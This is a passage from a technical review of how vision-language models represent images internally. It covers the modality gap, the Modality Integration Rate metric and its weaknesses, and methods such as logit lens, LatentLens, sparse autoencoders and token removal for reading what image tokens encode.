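Comparisons within one model avoid this problem. Idefics2's captions scored 66.1 on CIDEr, a measure of overlap with human captions, for the quarter of COCO images with the lowest error, and 40.8 for the quarter with the highest. LLaVA's captions scored 87.0 and 74.0, and Qwen2.5-VL's scores were almost the same for both quarters. Across individual images, the correlation between error and CIDEr was weak, at −0.21 for Idefics2 and −0.08 for LLaVA.

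The location of the error also mattered. On photographs taken by blind and partially sighted people, with the region containing the answer marked, LLaVA answered less accurately when the error was high inside that region and slightly more accurately when it was high elsewhere. In one photograph, LLaVA misread the fifth number, an 8, as 18, and the patches showing that number were among the ten with the highest error.

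## Distance between image tokens and text tokens inside the language model

In most models, image tokens and text tokens occupy separate regions inside the language model. Researchers call this separation the modality gap (a modality is a type of input) and can measure it directly. The best-known measure is the Modality Integration Rate (MIR). Huang, Dong and colleagues (2024) proposed it in *Deciphering Cross-Modal Alignment in Large Vision-Language Models with Modality Integration Rate* as a quick check on connector training.

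*TokenSwap* (2026), a benchmark that replaces some words in a question with pictures, instead uses "modality gap" to mean the accuracy that models lose through the swap. That loss was 13.5 percentage points with one picture and about 20 with more. Below, the term always refers to distance between representations.

### Why CLIP has a gap

CLIP's training rewards similarity between an image and its own caption, so one would expect the two to end up in the same place. They do not. Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, trace the observation to a 2022 paper by Liang and colleagues, and show that CLIP's vectors for the captioned photographs of COCO form two well-separated clusters, one for images and one for captions. The usual measure of the gap is the squared distance between the two averages:

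g = (mean image vector) − (mean text vector)

gap = ‖g‖²

Two groups can have the same average but different shapes, so *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) also uses the Wasserstein distance, which compares the whole distributions.

The gap survives training because CLIP's loss function depends only on comparisons. It is low when each image is closer to its own caption than to other captions, however far away that caption is. Suppose that every image vector xᵢ equals its caption vector yᵢ plus the same offset g, and that g is at right angles to every difference between captions. Then

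‖xᵢ − yⱼ‖² = ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖² + ‖g‖²

The offset adds the same amount to every squared distance, which cancels out of the loss. For example, if an image's squared distances to its own caption and to the next nearest caption are 0 and 1 without an offset, an offset of length 2 makes them 4 and 5 and leaves the loss unchanged.

Chowers and colleagues explain how training arrives at such a solution. An untrained model places all images in one tight cluster and all captions in another. They prove that the first training steps mainly shrink each cluster along the line between the two. Once neither cluster varies in that direction, later steps leave the offset unchanged and line up images with captions in the other directions. The proof for these later steps assumes a balanced matching between images and captions, which held approximately in the later stages of their small simulations. On this account,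 the gap is left over from the starting position and is not evidence that images and captions have different content.

The offset can still make the output less stable. If a caption's vector y shifts by a small error e, because of rounding or a change of wording, its squared distance to the image vector x changes by −2(x − y)·e + ‖e‖². The first term is typically larger when x and y are far apart, so a wide gap lets the same error more easily change which caption is nearest. Chowers and colleagues moved one group of vectors towards the average of the other after training. For many models, this made the output more stable under such errors without reducing accuracy on clean inputs.

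### When closing CLIP's gap lowers accuracy

The same shift can also reduce accuracy. Sato, Kiyama and colleagues tested it in *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (2026) on zero-shot classification, in which CLIP assigns an image to the class whose description, such as "a photo of a dog", has the most similar vector. They moved every image vector x to x − αg and every class vector t to t + αg. At α = 0.5 the two averages coincide, before the vectors are scaled back to length 1. On ten image datasets, the gap shrank steadily as α grew, but accuracy rose at first, then fell.

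Multiplying out the new similarity score shows why:

(x − αg) · (t + αg) = x·t + α x·g − α g·t − α²‖g‖²

For a given image, only the first and third terms differ between classes. The third term is a bonus that depends only on the class. Suppose a photograph of a dog scores 0.28 with "dog" and 0.25 with "frog", and that g·t is −0.40 for "dog" and −0.48 for "frog". At α = 0.5 the bonuses are 0.20 and 0.24, so "frog" has the higher total, 0.49 to 0.48. "Frog" gets the same 0.04 advantage over "dog" on every photograph, so predictions concentrate on the few classes with the largest bonuses.

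Sato and colleagues found this pattern in the data. At α = 0.5, the size of a class's bonus correlated with the number of images assigned to that class (average Spearman correlation 0.74). At the setting with the lowest accuracy, 33,804 previously correct predictions became wrong, compared with 1,556 at the best setting. On average, the five most common wrong classes accounted for 67% of these errors. Subtracting the bonus from the scores recovered part of the lost accuracy on most datasets, which is good evidence that the bonus was a cause of the loss.

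The theory of Chowers and colleagues implies that the shift should be harmless. If g is at right angles to every difference between class vectors, then g·t is the same for all classes and the bonus changes nothing. Real CLIP vectors evidently meet this condition only roughly, and the deviations matter more as the shift grows. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) reports a similar result for a larger CLIP model. Shifting its vectors narrowed the gap, measured as an angle, from 78° to 68°, and all six performance scores fell by 0.2 to 1.9 points.

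Other ways of closing the gap had better results. In experiments by Sato and colleagues, CLIPRefine, which trains the model further, narrowed the gap while maintaining or improving accuracy. *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics* (2026) changes the training loss and links the smaller gap to better grouping of items by meaning. Sato and colleagues limit their conclusion to classification with a fixed list of classes and allow that a smaller gap may help retrieval. The method used to close the gap seems to matter more than how small the gap becomes.

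### The gap in models with a connector

LLaVA and similar models have a gap for a simpler reason. As described earlier, connector training has no term for the distance between image tokens and word vectors, so nothing pulls them together directly. The most obvious difference is in length. Li, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *The Unseen Bias*, measured the average length of the vectors in four models:

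| Model | Image vectors before the connector | Image tokens after the connector | Text tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 28.7 | 40.0 | 1.08 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 3,484 | 56.9 | 0.86 |
| KimiVL | 137.9 | 4.8 | 0.85 |
| GLM-4.1V | 47.4 | 4.6 | 0.80 |

*LatentLens* (2026) also found that image token vectors were longer than text token vectors in all nine combinations of three vision encoders and three language models, often 10 to 100 times as long.

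Image and text tokens also point in different directions. Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2026), in *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models*, compared tokens entering the language models of Qwen2.5-VL-32B, Gemma-3-12B and InternVL3-14B. The average cosine similarity was 0.21 between two tokens of the same kind and 0.02 between an image token and a text token. A linear classifier told the two kinds apart without error.

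Length affects how quickly a token's direction can change. Each layer of a current language model computes an update from a rescaled copy of the token's vector, then adds the update to the original vector. The size of the update therefore does not depend on the vector's length, and the same update turns a long vector less than a short one. If the update has size C and is at right angles to a vector h, the vector turns by an angle θ with

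tan θ = C / ‖h‖

With C = 1, a text token of length 1 turns by 45°, while an image token of length 40 turns by 1.4°. Li, Xue and colleagues call this representational inertia. In every model they tested, image tokens changed direction more slowly from layer to layer than text tokens, and the difference was smaller in models with shorter image tokens.

*Process then Retrieve* (Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues, 2026) found similar behaviour in PaliGemma-3B, a Google model with 18 layers. Its image tokens hardly changed direction in the first ten layers. Overwriting the image tokens in layers 15 to 17 with their own versions from layers 2 to 4 barely changed the model's next-word probabilities. The KL divergence, which is 0 for identical probabilities, was 0.20, compared with 34.23 for the same operation on text tokens. This contrast is weaker evidence than it looks, because the text tokens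 include the final position, from which the model predicts the next word, so overwriting them was bound to disrupt the output. Also, if the text tokens had already received the image information they needed before layer 15, changing the image tokens after that would have little effect even if the replacements were poor.

Huang and colleagues measured the gap layer by layer in several models. In most of them, it was wide in the first few layers and closed towards the middle. Part of this narrowing may come from changes in token length alone. Their measure expresses distances relative to the average length of the text tokens, which are short at first and grow quickly as updates accumulate, whereas the long image tokens don't grow as quickly. The relative distance can therefore shrink even if the image tokens don't change direction.

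Not every model shows the narrowing. *MoDES* (2025) plots the tokens of a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, and finds image and text tokens apart at every layer. The two-dimensional plot uses t-SNE, which does not preserve distances, so it shows that the tokens are separated but not how far apart they are.

Image and text representations can be far apart and still be organised alike, because a large common offset can separate them, as in CLIP. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) subtracts an average from the image representations in Gemma 3 4B and compares them with those of words. In early and late layers, "apple" was closer to pictures of apples than to pictures of oranges, and the reverse held for "orange". The middle layers did not show this pattern, but all layers of InternVL did.

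*Mind the Gap No More* (2026) argues that representing images as entries in the same vocabulary as words, instead of using an encoder and a connector, removes the gap because one table supplies the vectors for both. A shared table does not by itself force image entries to lie among the word entries, so whether the gap closes still depends on how the model learns them.

### How to compute MIR

Huang and colleagues compute MIR in five steps, normally with 100 images and 100 texts.

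1. Run the images and texts through the model. At each layer k, put all image tokens from all images into one pool and all text tokens into another.
2. Divide every token in both pools by the average length of the text tokens at that layer. Text tokens then have an average length of 1, and image tokens keep their length relative to text. This makes layers comparable, because vectors tend to get longer with depth.
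3. Drop tokens of extreme length, using a cut-off of three standard deviations.
4. Compute the Fréchet distance between the two pools, which depends only on their averages μ and their covariance matrices Σ. A covariance matrix records how much the vectors spread in each direction.
5. Add up the distances over all layers and take the logarithm.

The formula is

MIR = log Σₖ [ ‖μ_v − μ_t‖² + Tr(Σ_v + Σ_t − 2(Σ_v Σ_t)^½) ]

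where v stands for image tokens, t for text tokens, and Tr for the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. All four quantities are those of layer k. The first term measures how far apart the centres are, and the second how much the shapes differ. Lower values mean a smaller gap.

If the vectors had only one entry each, the distance at a layer would be

(μ_v − μ_t)² + (σ_v − σ_t)²

where σ is the standard deviation, or spread. Take an invented model with two layers. After scaling, the centres are 2 apart in layer 1 and the spreads are 1.0 and 0.4, so the distance is 2² + 0.6² = 4.36. In layer 2 the centres are 0.5 apart and the spreads are 1.0 and 0.9, so the distance is 0.5² + 0.1² = 0.26. The sum is 4.62, and 94% of it comes from layer 1. Real models behave in the same way, since Huang and colleagues note that the wide gap in the early layers dominates MIR.

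The MIR formula says only "log", without a base, but published token lengths point to base 10. LLaVA-1.5 has an MIR of 3.37, which corresponds to a sum of Fréchet distances across layers of about 2,400 in base 10 or 29 in the natural base. Li, Xue and colleagues measured the model's image token vectors as about 37 times as long as its text token vectors when they enter the language model. Two pools that differ that much in length have a Fréchet distance of at least roughly (37 − 1)², or 1,300, which is far more than 29. For the natural base to fit, the ratio would have to drop below about 6.4 within the first layer. The two groups may have measured the model at different stages of training, so base 10 is an inference, not a certainty. The base does not affect the order in which MIR ranks models.

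### MIR during the training of LLaVA-1.5

Huang and colleagues trained the connector of LLaVA-1.5 7B on between 100,000 and 1.8 million captioned images, then gave every version the same fine-tuning on 665,000 instruction samples. They wanted a score, computed before the fine-tuning, that would show how good the finished model would be. Training loss did not, because it kept falling as data grew while benchmark results levelled off before one million samples. MIR levelled off with the results. The supplement to the 2025 conference version, *Deciphering Cross-Modal Alignment in Large Vision-Language Models via Modality Integration Rate*, gives the values:

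| Captioned images | MIR after connector training | Average of 7 benchmarks after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 5.041 | 56.5 |
| 200,000 | 4.477 | 58.1 |
| 400,000 | 3.576 | 59.5 |
| 600,000 | 3.245 | 59.9 |
| 800,000 | 3.192 | 60.0 |
| 1 million | 3.133 | 59.6 |
| 1.2 million | 3.187 | 60.1 |
| 1.4 million | 3.131 | 59.8 |
| 1.6 million | 3.176 | 60.0 |
| 1.8 million | 3.206 | 59.8 |

Across these ten runs, Pearson's r between MIR and the benchmark average is −0.98, but Spearman's rho is only −0.57. The strong r comes mostly from the smallest datasets. From 800,000 images onwards, the benchmark average stays within half a point and MIR within 0.08, and a lower MIR does not correspond to a better result. MIR could therefore be used to find the point where more data stopped helping, but not to pick the best run beyond it.

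MIR also tracked the benchmark average better than the loss did when a model trained on the same data twice. The loss dropped sharply at the start of the second pass because the model had memorised some of its training data, but MIR and the benchmark average did not change.

Similar differences in MIR can correspond to very different gaps in benchmark scores. Huang and colleagues compared connectors, testing three sizes of a simple network and the Q-Former, which uses attention to condense an image into a few vectors. MIR ranked all four correctly. But the one-layer and two-layer networks differed by 0.27 in MIR and 0.3 points on the benchmarks, while the one-layer network and the Q-Former differed by 0.22 in MIR and 9.9 points on the benchmarks.

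Computing MIR on 100 samples took 66 seconds on one graphics card, and 20 samples were enough for a stable value.

### Why unrelated text gives the same MIR

Huang and colleagues also computed MIR for 100 COCO photographs, first with their own captions and then with passages from news articles cut to the same length. The value hardly changed. They present this stability as an advantage, because the score then reflects the model rather than the choice of test data. Their default test set already pairs images with unrelated text, combining photographs that contain writing with news articles.

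The Fréchet distance is insensitive to pairing because the first step of the calculation pools the tokens, which discards the information about which text belongs to which image. The distance then compares only the averages and spreads of the pools. If a connector ignored the picture and output word vectors drawn at random from ordinary text, its image tokens would have almost the same distribution as text tokens at the input to the language model. The distance would be near zero, although the tokens would convey nothing about the image. Mutual k-NN, by contrast, depends on the pairing of images and captions but not on how far apart the two groups lie.

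Null calibration cannot fix this, because shuffling the captions leaves the pools almost the same. A low MIR is evidence that the image tokens resemble text tokens statistically, but other tests are needed to determine whether an image token resembles the words for what it depicts.

MIR may also depend heavily on the lengths of the token vectors. When image tokens are much longer than text tokens, the Fréchet distance is roughly the average squared length of the image tokens after scaling. The small effect of sample size on MIR fits this reading, since average length can be estimated from few tokens. The average MIR over ten tests with one sample each was 3.380, compared with 3.376 for tests with 1,000 samples, even though a single image gives LLaVA-1.5 only 576 image tokens, far too few to determine the covariance of vectors with 4,096 entries. By the same reasoning, dividing the output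 of LLaVA-1.5's connector by ten would greatly reduce the distance at the input without changing the direction of any image token.

### Does a narrower gap make a better model?

Huang and colleagues tried to narrow the gap with a module called MoCa (Modality Calibration). After each layer of the language model, it multiplies every image token by a learned vector u, entry by entry, and adds a second learned vector b:

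new token = u × token + b

Every layer has its own u, which starts as all ones, and its own b, which starts as all zeros, so MoCa changes nothing at first. Text tokens bypass the module.

| Model | MIR without MoCa | MIR with MoCa | Benchmark average without MoCa | Benchmark average with MoCa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 3.374 | 3.162 | 59.1 | 60.6 |
| Mini-Gemini 7B | 2.667 | 2.514 | 62.1 | 63.0 |
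| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 2.546 | 2.439 | 61.1 | 62.4 |

The gains on the two 7B models are 1.5 and 0.9 points. Nearly half of the gain on LLaVA-1.5 7B came from one of nine benchmarks, MMStar, where the score rose from 30.3 to 36.5, while the score on MME fell. The experiment does not show that the smaller gap caused the improvement. MoCa's vectors are trained on the ordinary objective, not on MIR, and they give the model extra parameters for handling images. Better handling of images could lower MIR and raise the scores independently.

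Li, Xue and colleagues added a normalisation layer after LLaVA-1.5's connector so that image tokens start out about as long as text tokens. They report gains on many image benchmarks and on MMLU, a text-only test. Here too, the method changed more than the gap. Scaling the image tokens down that far would have almost stopped the training signal from reaching the parts before the new layer, so they added a compensating mechanism, which affects how the connector learns.

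*DeepInsert* (Choraria, Wu and colleagues, 2025) raises a different doubt about MIR. It trained versions of LLaVA-1.5 in which image tokens skip the first layers of the language model and join the text tokens at a later layer. When image tokens entered at layer 4, the models matched or beat the standard version on average. When they entered at layer 8, the models performed about 1% worse, and the 7B version avoided a quarter of the computation on image tokens. Image tokens can therefore largely do without the early layers, provided that the connector has learned to supply a later one, yet the gap is widest in those early layers and they contribute most to MIR.

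Some separation may be useful. Hua and colleagues gave models an image with a caption that described something else and asked what was in the image or what was in the caption. The three models they examined closely normally use markers to show where an image begins and ends. With the markers removed, the models chose the right source less often but still well above chance overall. They still reported image content accurately but were near chance for the caption, which looks like any other text in the prompt. Even with the image and caption markers swapped, the models did not reverse their answers. Hua and colleagues conclude that the models rely partly on the difference between image and text tokens to tell where information came from. If the tokens were indistinguishable, the markers and the order of the input would be the only cues.

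Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Cross-Modal Alignment*, treat the gap as something to measure and use. They note that some content, such as visual texture or the tone of a sentence, belongs naturally to one modality. Their Modality Dominance Score sorts a model's internal features by whether they respond mainly to images, mainly to language, or to both. They use these features to study how models perceive gender, to construct inputs that mislead a model, and to steer image generation. If a model needs all three kinds of feature, making its image and text representations coincide completely would be the wrong goal.

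## Finding out what individual image tokens encode

MIR compares whole pools of tokens, so a low value does not show that the token for an image patch showing a dog resembles the word "dog". To check this, researchers translate individual image tokens into words and measure how often the words fit the picture. Published rates range from about 2% to 86% of tokens. Some of this spread comes from differences between models, but much of it comes from which vectors researchers compare the tokens with and what they accept as a fit.

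### The logit lens

A language model has one output vector for every entry in its vocabulary. To predict the next token, it multiplies its last-layer vector at the final position by each output vector, and the entry with the largest product is the most probable continuation. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist proposed for text models in 2020, applies this step to a vector h from any position and any layer:

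score(word) = u_word · h

Here u_word is the word's output vector. The word with the highest score is the reading of h.

Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, applied the logit lens to the image tokens of LLaVA-1.5. They used 170 COCO photographs, each containing an object about half as wide and a third as high as the picture, and measured the percentage of tokens covering the object that the lens decoded as its class name. In the best layer for each photograph, this percentage averaged 23.7%, and the best layer was on average layer 25.7 of 33. For Qwen2-VL-2B, on 253 photographs, the figures were 6.5% and layer 25.1 of 29. Choosing the best layer for each photograph raises these percentages, just as reporting the best pair of layers raises mutual k-NN.

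Requiring an exact class name is also strict. The lens decoded tokens on one patterned sweater as "diam" (for "diamond") and "cross", which describe the patch well but would count as misses. Neo and colleagues were surprised that the lens worked at all, since LLaVA isn't trained to make predictions at image positions.

A reading is a likely next word, so it may not describe the token. In *LatentLens*, an image of the written word "couch" gave the readings "es" and "potato", both plausible continuations of "couch".

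A component that all image tokens share can also hide what is specific to one of them. Suppose every image token has 3 as its first entry and the token for a bench is (3, 1). If the output vector is (1, 0) for a comma and (0, 2) for "bench", the token's dot products with them are 3 and 2, so it is read as a comma. Subtracting the shared part (3, 0) leaves (0, 1), which scores 0 and 2, so the token is read as "bench". *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) reports this pattern in layers 26 to 28 of a language model, where image patches were read as punctuation, articles and prepositions until the experimenters removed a shared text component. The readings then included "bench", "refrigerator" and "deck".

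### Nearest neighbours among words in context

The output vocabulary suits late layers, which are close to the model's output. For earlier layers, an experimenter can compare image tokens with the input vectors, which the language model looks up for each word before its first layer. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, computed the cosine similarity between each image token and every input vector and kept the five nearest entries. About 2% of tokens inside an object's bounding box had the object's label among those five when they entered the language model. The share rose to about 10% by layer 7 and stayed there.

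*LatentLens* starts from the idea that a vector in the middle of a language model represents a word in its context, so neither vocabulary is the natural thing to compare it with. The method has four steps.

1. Run 2.99 million short descriptions of image regions, such as "stone tower with gold clocks", through the language model. Store the vectors of their words at eight layers, keeping at most 20 per vocabulary entry and layer.
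2. Run an image through the vision-language model and take an image token's vector at some layer.
3. Compute its cosine similarity with the stored vectors from all eight layers, and keep the five nearest words.
4. Give the five words to GPT-5, together with the picture and a red box around the patch and its eight neighbours. The token counts as interpretable if at least one word names something in the box, relates to it more loosely, or names something elsewhere in the picture.

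The score is the share of image tokens judged interpretable, measured on 100 patches per model and layer. It averaged 68% across 15 models and all layers. With the same judge, nearest neighbours among input vectors scored 32% and the logit lens scored 24%. The judge, GPT-5, agreed with human annotators in 84.4% of 1,020 cases.

The 68% score has no chance baseline, and two control experiments suggest that chance is well above zero. A connector trained for only 100 steps scored about 12%. Another model, trained only to answer whether an object was at the top or bottom of the picture, scored about 38%, although its accepted words were a few generic ones such as "upper", "background" and "outside". Giving the judge words from a different picture would measure chance agreement directly, as shuffled captions do for mutual k-NN. In the caption-trained models, however, 65% to 75% of the accepted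 words named something visible in the patch, so generic words cannot account for most of the score.

The score did not track caption quality either. Models built on DINOv2 were about as interpretable as those built on CLIP and SigLIP, but a GPT-4o judge gave the DINOv2 models' captions an average of 4.4 out of 10, compared with 6.8 for the others.

The result also depends on how the experimenter scales the vectors. Among finished models, Molmo-7B-D averaged 86%, while Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B reached only 33% to 35%. A November 2026 update to the paper attributes the low values to hub neighbours, a few stored text vectors that were nearest to most image tokens whatever the picture showed. In the update, subtracting the mean from each vector entry and dividing by the standard deviation, separately for images and text, keeps the share at roughly 50% to 80% in every layer.

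### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) splits a vector into features without using the vocabulary. It is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's vectors from a long list of directions, using only a few at a time:

h ≈ b + Σₖ zₖ dₖ

The dₖ are the learned directions, called features, and b is a constant vector. Each zₖ measures how strongly feature k is active, and nearly all of them are zero. Researchers describe a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most. If an SAE trained on text can rebuild an image token from a few features, the token is made up of directions the language model already uses for text.

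Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, tested this at every layer of Gemma-2-2b-it, a small Google language model. They froze both it and a CLIP encoder and trained only a linear connector, so existing SAEs for Gemma still fitted the language model exactly. They then took three measurements at each layer:

- the reconstruction error, which is the squared distance between an image token and its rebuilt version, averaged over the tokens of 5,000 examples;
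- the share of features that were active;
- the share of 1,000 examples in which GPT-4o matched the description of at least one of the three strongest features to something in the image. They first discarded features that were active on more than 5% of images or 0.5% of the text data.

As a baseline, Venhoff and colleagues put the information from each image into words and ran the text through the same model. The reconstruction error and the number of active features fell, the match rate rose steeply, and all three settled at around layer 18 of 26. They conclude that image representations fit the language model's features only from the middle layers on.

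The reconstruction error is weaker evidence than the match rate, because it grows with the length of the vector. If an SAE misses the same fraction of two vectors and one is ten times as long, the longer one has 100 times the error. The model also answered only 39.6% of questions correctly on GQA, a benchmark about photographs, compared with 62.0% for LLaVA-1.5, whose language model was trained on images. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) ran a small exploratory test on LLaVA-1.5. For most of the ImageNet classes examined, the most active 1% of features for images of the class overlapped with those for text about it.

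SAEs can also separate the features that images and text share from those specific to one of them. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* does this for six CLIP-type models, using a million of their image and text vectors. Ordinary SAEs tend to find separate features for images and text in such models, even though the models learned to match the two. The paper attributes part of this separation to the SAE, because many different sets of features can rebuild the same vectors almost equally well. Its version adds a small reward for activating the same features on an image and its caption. The paper then classes a feature as shared if its average squared activation is similar for images and text.

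For CLIP ViT-B/32, the reward hardly changed how well the SAE rebuilt the vectors (R² fell from 0.86 to 0.84), but it changed which features appeared to matter. The paper's ratio of image-caption agreement carried by shared features to that carried by single-modality features rose from 0.33 to 4.2.

Rewarding shared features could create features that don't exist, so the paper also tested both SAEs on artificial data with known features. When images and text had no identical features, both SAEs recovered the true activation patterns about equally well, with mean similarities of 0.83 for the ordinary SAE and 0.81 for the new one. When identical features existed, the ordinary SAE reached 0.29 and the new one 0.52. This supports the method, though recovery was still far from complete.

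### Why the counts and the layers disagree

| Study | Vectors compared with the token | What counts as a match | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neo and colleagues | Output vocabulary | Top word is the object's class | 23.7% (LLaVA-1.5) and 6.5% (Qwen2-VL-2B) of object tokens, best layer |
| Fan and colleagues | Input vocabulary | Object's label among five nearest | About 2% of object tokens at the input, 10% from layer 7 |
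| *LatentLens* | Output vocabulary | GPT-5 accepts one of five words | 24% of all tokens, averaged over layers |
| *LatentLens* | Input vocabulary | GPT-5 accepts one of five words | 32% of all tokens, averaged over layers |
| *LatentLens* | Words in context | GPT-5 accepts one of five words | 68% of all tokens, averaged over layers |

The three *LatentLens* rows use the same models, patches and judge, so the rise from 24% to 68% comes entirely from the comparison vectors. Fan and colleagues also used the input vocabulary. Their 10% and the 32% in *LatentLens* differ mainly in what counts as a match, although the models and tokens differ too. A judge that accepts any related word will pass many tokens that fail an exact-label match.

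The methods also give different results by layer. Neo and colleagues found the best readings at around layer 25 and Venhoff and colleagues found convergence at around layer 18, while *LatentLens* found most tokens interpretable from the input on. *LatentLens* also recorded which layer the nearest text vectors came from, and this largely explains the difference. Image tokens at the input were most similar to text vectors from the middle of the language model, often layer 8 or 16. An SAE for layer 2 is trained only on layer-2 text, so it fits such a token badly, while the *LatentLens* library includes middle-layer text and so contains a close match. Text vectors resemble the output vocabulary only near the end of the network, so the logit lens finds a match later still. In the models with a frozen language model, image tokens often kept a cosine similarity above 0.8 with their own input vectors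 up to the middle layers. They seem to enter the model already resembling middle-layer text and to change little until they reach those layers.

Some content has no obvious word. In *Beyond the Vocabulary*, Kitano, Nishida and colleagues (2026) looked for such content by applying independent component analysis to the image tokens alone, without a vocabulary. This method finds directions along which the tokens' scores are statistically independent. They ran 740 COCO photographs through three models, extracted 740 directions per layer, and examined the 100 highest-scoring tokens for each direction. They counted a direction as object-related if most of those tokens lay on the same class of object, and as position-related if the tokens' coordinates varied by less than the size of one token's region.

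Some directions picked out broccoli or zebras, others the upper left or lower right of the image, and a few picked out black areas. In Qwen3-VL-8B, position directions became much more common in the deeper layers while object directions became rarer. In LLaVA-1.5 and Gemma 3 4B, object directions became rarer towards the middle layers and then more common again, while position directions stayed rare throughout. Kitano and colleagues caution that having fewer object directions does not mean object information has disappeared, since it may be spread over several directions. A token that mainly encodes "upper left" would probably fail any test that looks for an object's name.

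### Removing tokens

All these scores describe what an experimenter can extract from a token, which may differ from what the model uses. *LatentLens* states in its appendix that the effect of its readings on the model's answers is untested. The team tried setting 30% of the tokens to zero, either interpretable or uninterpretable ones, but some of the language models behaved oddly and the results were too preliminary to report.

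An all-zero vector is unlike any input the model was trained on, so a wrong answer after zeroing may be due to the strange input rather than the lost information. Neo and colleagues avoided this problem by replacing tokens with an average image token, computed from 50,000 ImageNet images. They used 4,318 COCO photographs, each with one small object of interest covering 2% to 4% of the picture, and asked LLaVA-1.5 to describe each image or to say whether the object was present. On 100 further images, they asked open questions such as "What is on the bed?". The table gives the percentage of originally correct answers that became wrong.

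| Tokens replaced | Average number | Description | Yes or no | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the object | 12.6 | 33% | 15% | 33% |
| On the object and next to it | 33.4 | 72% | 51% | 87% |
| Highest influence on the answer, by gradients | 40 | 49% | 36% | 50% |
| Random | 40 | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Unusually long vectors | 3.1 | 5% | 0% | 3% |

Replacing the tokens on and around the object hurt performance far more than replacing 40 random tokens, and more than replacing the 40 that a standard attribution method ranked highest. The effect is large partly because Neo and colleagues kept only images where the model failed to name the object once noise covered it. But this selection does not explain why replacing random tokens mattered so little.

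Including the ring of tokens next to the object more than doubled the damage. These tokens evidently carry information about the object, but a score that checks for the object's label would treat them as background because they lie outside it.

In a second test on the 100 open questions, Neo and colleagues prevented the final position, where the model produces its answer, from attending to the object tokens and their neighbours. Performance fell to 82% of its original level when they blocked this attention in layers 15 to 24, and to 67% when they blocked it in all layers. Much of the information must therefore reach the answer through other tokens.

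Fan and colleagues removed tokens that seemed to carry no information. In LLaVA-1.5 7B, about 30% of image tokens formed a cluster that was nearly the same for every picture, and their nearest words were punctuation and word fragments. Deleting these "dead" tokens raised the average over several groups of benchmarks from 52.7 to 53.7, while deleting the same number of other tokens at random lowered it to 50.1. The unreadable tokens were therefore unnecessary here. The small loss from random deletion also shows that the remaining tokens overlap heavily in content, so a token can be informative and still be dispensable.

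### Removing features

*Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* applies the removal test to features. It rebuilds each image and text vector from the shared features alone and measures how often a search still returns the right match. The table gives the drop in this rate for features from an ordinary SAE and from the SAE with the added reward. A negative value means the rate rose.

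| Model | Loss, ordinary SAE | Loss, SAE with reward |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.224 | 0.125 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.039 | 0.021 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.037 | 0.018 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| SigLIP | 0.023 | 0.006 |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.007 | −0.006 |

For five of the six models, features that responded only to images or only to text contributed almost nothing to matching. Removing them also nearly closed the modality gap, which shifting the averages had not done. Performance fell by 0.125 for CLIP ViT-B/32, the smaller of the two original CLIP models, so the paper's statement that performance does not suffer is too strong for that model.

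The test uses SAE reconstructions, which capture only 74% to 89% of the variance in the original vectors, so the missing part could matter too. The models don't include a language model that generates text, so it is unknown whether the image tokens of LLaVA or Qwen show the same split into shared and single-modality features.

### Readable but unused, unreadable but needed

In a picture of apples, Neo and colleagues found some background tokens that gave what seemed to be the number of apples. Replacing those tokens did not change the model's description, and the numbers still appeared in the readings afterwards, so the language model had probably produced them from other tokens.

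Tokens away from an object can also strongly affect a model's answer about it. *Where To Look?* (2026) corrupted images and measured how much each vision encoder token contributed to the answer. Qwen-2.5 and DeepSeek-VL both had tokens with a strong effect, but these were not consistently located on the object in question. This is compatible with the replacement test on LLaVA-1.5, because that test used only images where the object's own region was indispensable. An encoder's attention can move information about an object to a distant patch, and a method that checks each token against the content of its own patch would then classify the token as unreadable or wrong.

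Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, estimated how often a model answers wrongly even though its image tokens contain the right answer. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of objects in about 6,000 photographs. Their probe uses the logit lens to compare the right word only with competing words. For each token on a yellow object, for example, it computes the share of words such as "red" and "blue" that rank below "yellow". The right word can beat all its competitors and still be far down the full list, which is one reason the probe finds content that reading only the top word misses. A simple classifier combines the scores from all layers, and a separate attention-based probe checks that the model has located the object.

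By this measure, the evidence was present in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. To allow for mistakes by the probe, Veikherman and colleagues added noise to the object in each image and ran the probe again. Let μ be the true share of errors in which the evidence is present. If the probe reports "absent" at least as often for errors that truly lack the evidence as it does for the noisy images, then

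(1 − μ) × P(absent, noisy images) ≤ P(absent, original images)

For LLaVA, the right-hand side is 15.6%. The published lower limit for μ is 77.5%, which implies that the probe's output was "absent" for about 69% of the noisy images, since 0.156 / 0.69 is about 0.225, or 1 − 0.775. Qwen's lower limit for μ is 61.0%.

The assumption behind this limit may fail for objects with a typical colour. If the tokens for a fire engine contain nothing about its colour, the probe could still rank "red" first because the tokens for "fire engine" and "red" are associated, and so report evidence that is not there. Noise over the object also weakens this cue, so the probe would report "absent" more often for noisy images than for real cases of missing evidence. The true share could then be below the limit.

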